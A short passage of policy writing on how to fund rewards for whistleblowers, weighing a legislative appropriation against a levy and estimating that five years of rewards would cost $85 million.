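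An appropriation from the legislature is the easiest way to start, because it needs neither past penalties nor a system for collecting a levy, but it is also the easiest source to cut. An engineer who reports in 2027 needs to know that the money will still be there in 2029, after an election and perhaps intense lobbying by the company she reported. The legislature could reduce the risk of cuts by setting aside several years of rewards at once. Five years would cost $85 million, just over a quarter of what the SEC's fund held in September 2025.

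A levy is probably the best permanent source for the fixed sums. An appropriation could cover the first year or two, and any money left over from large penalties could reduce the levy later.
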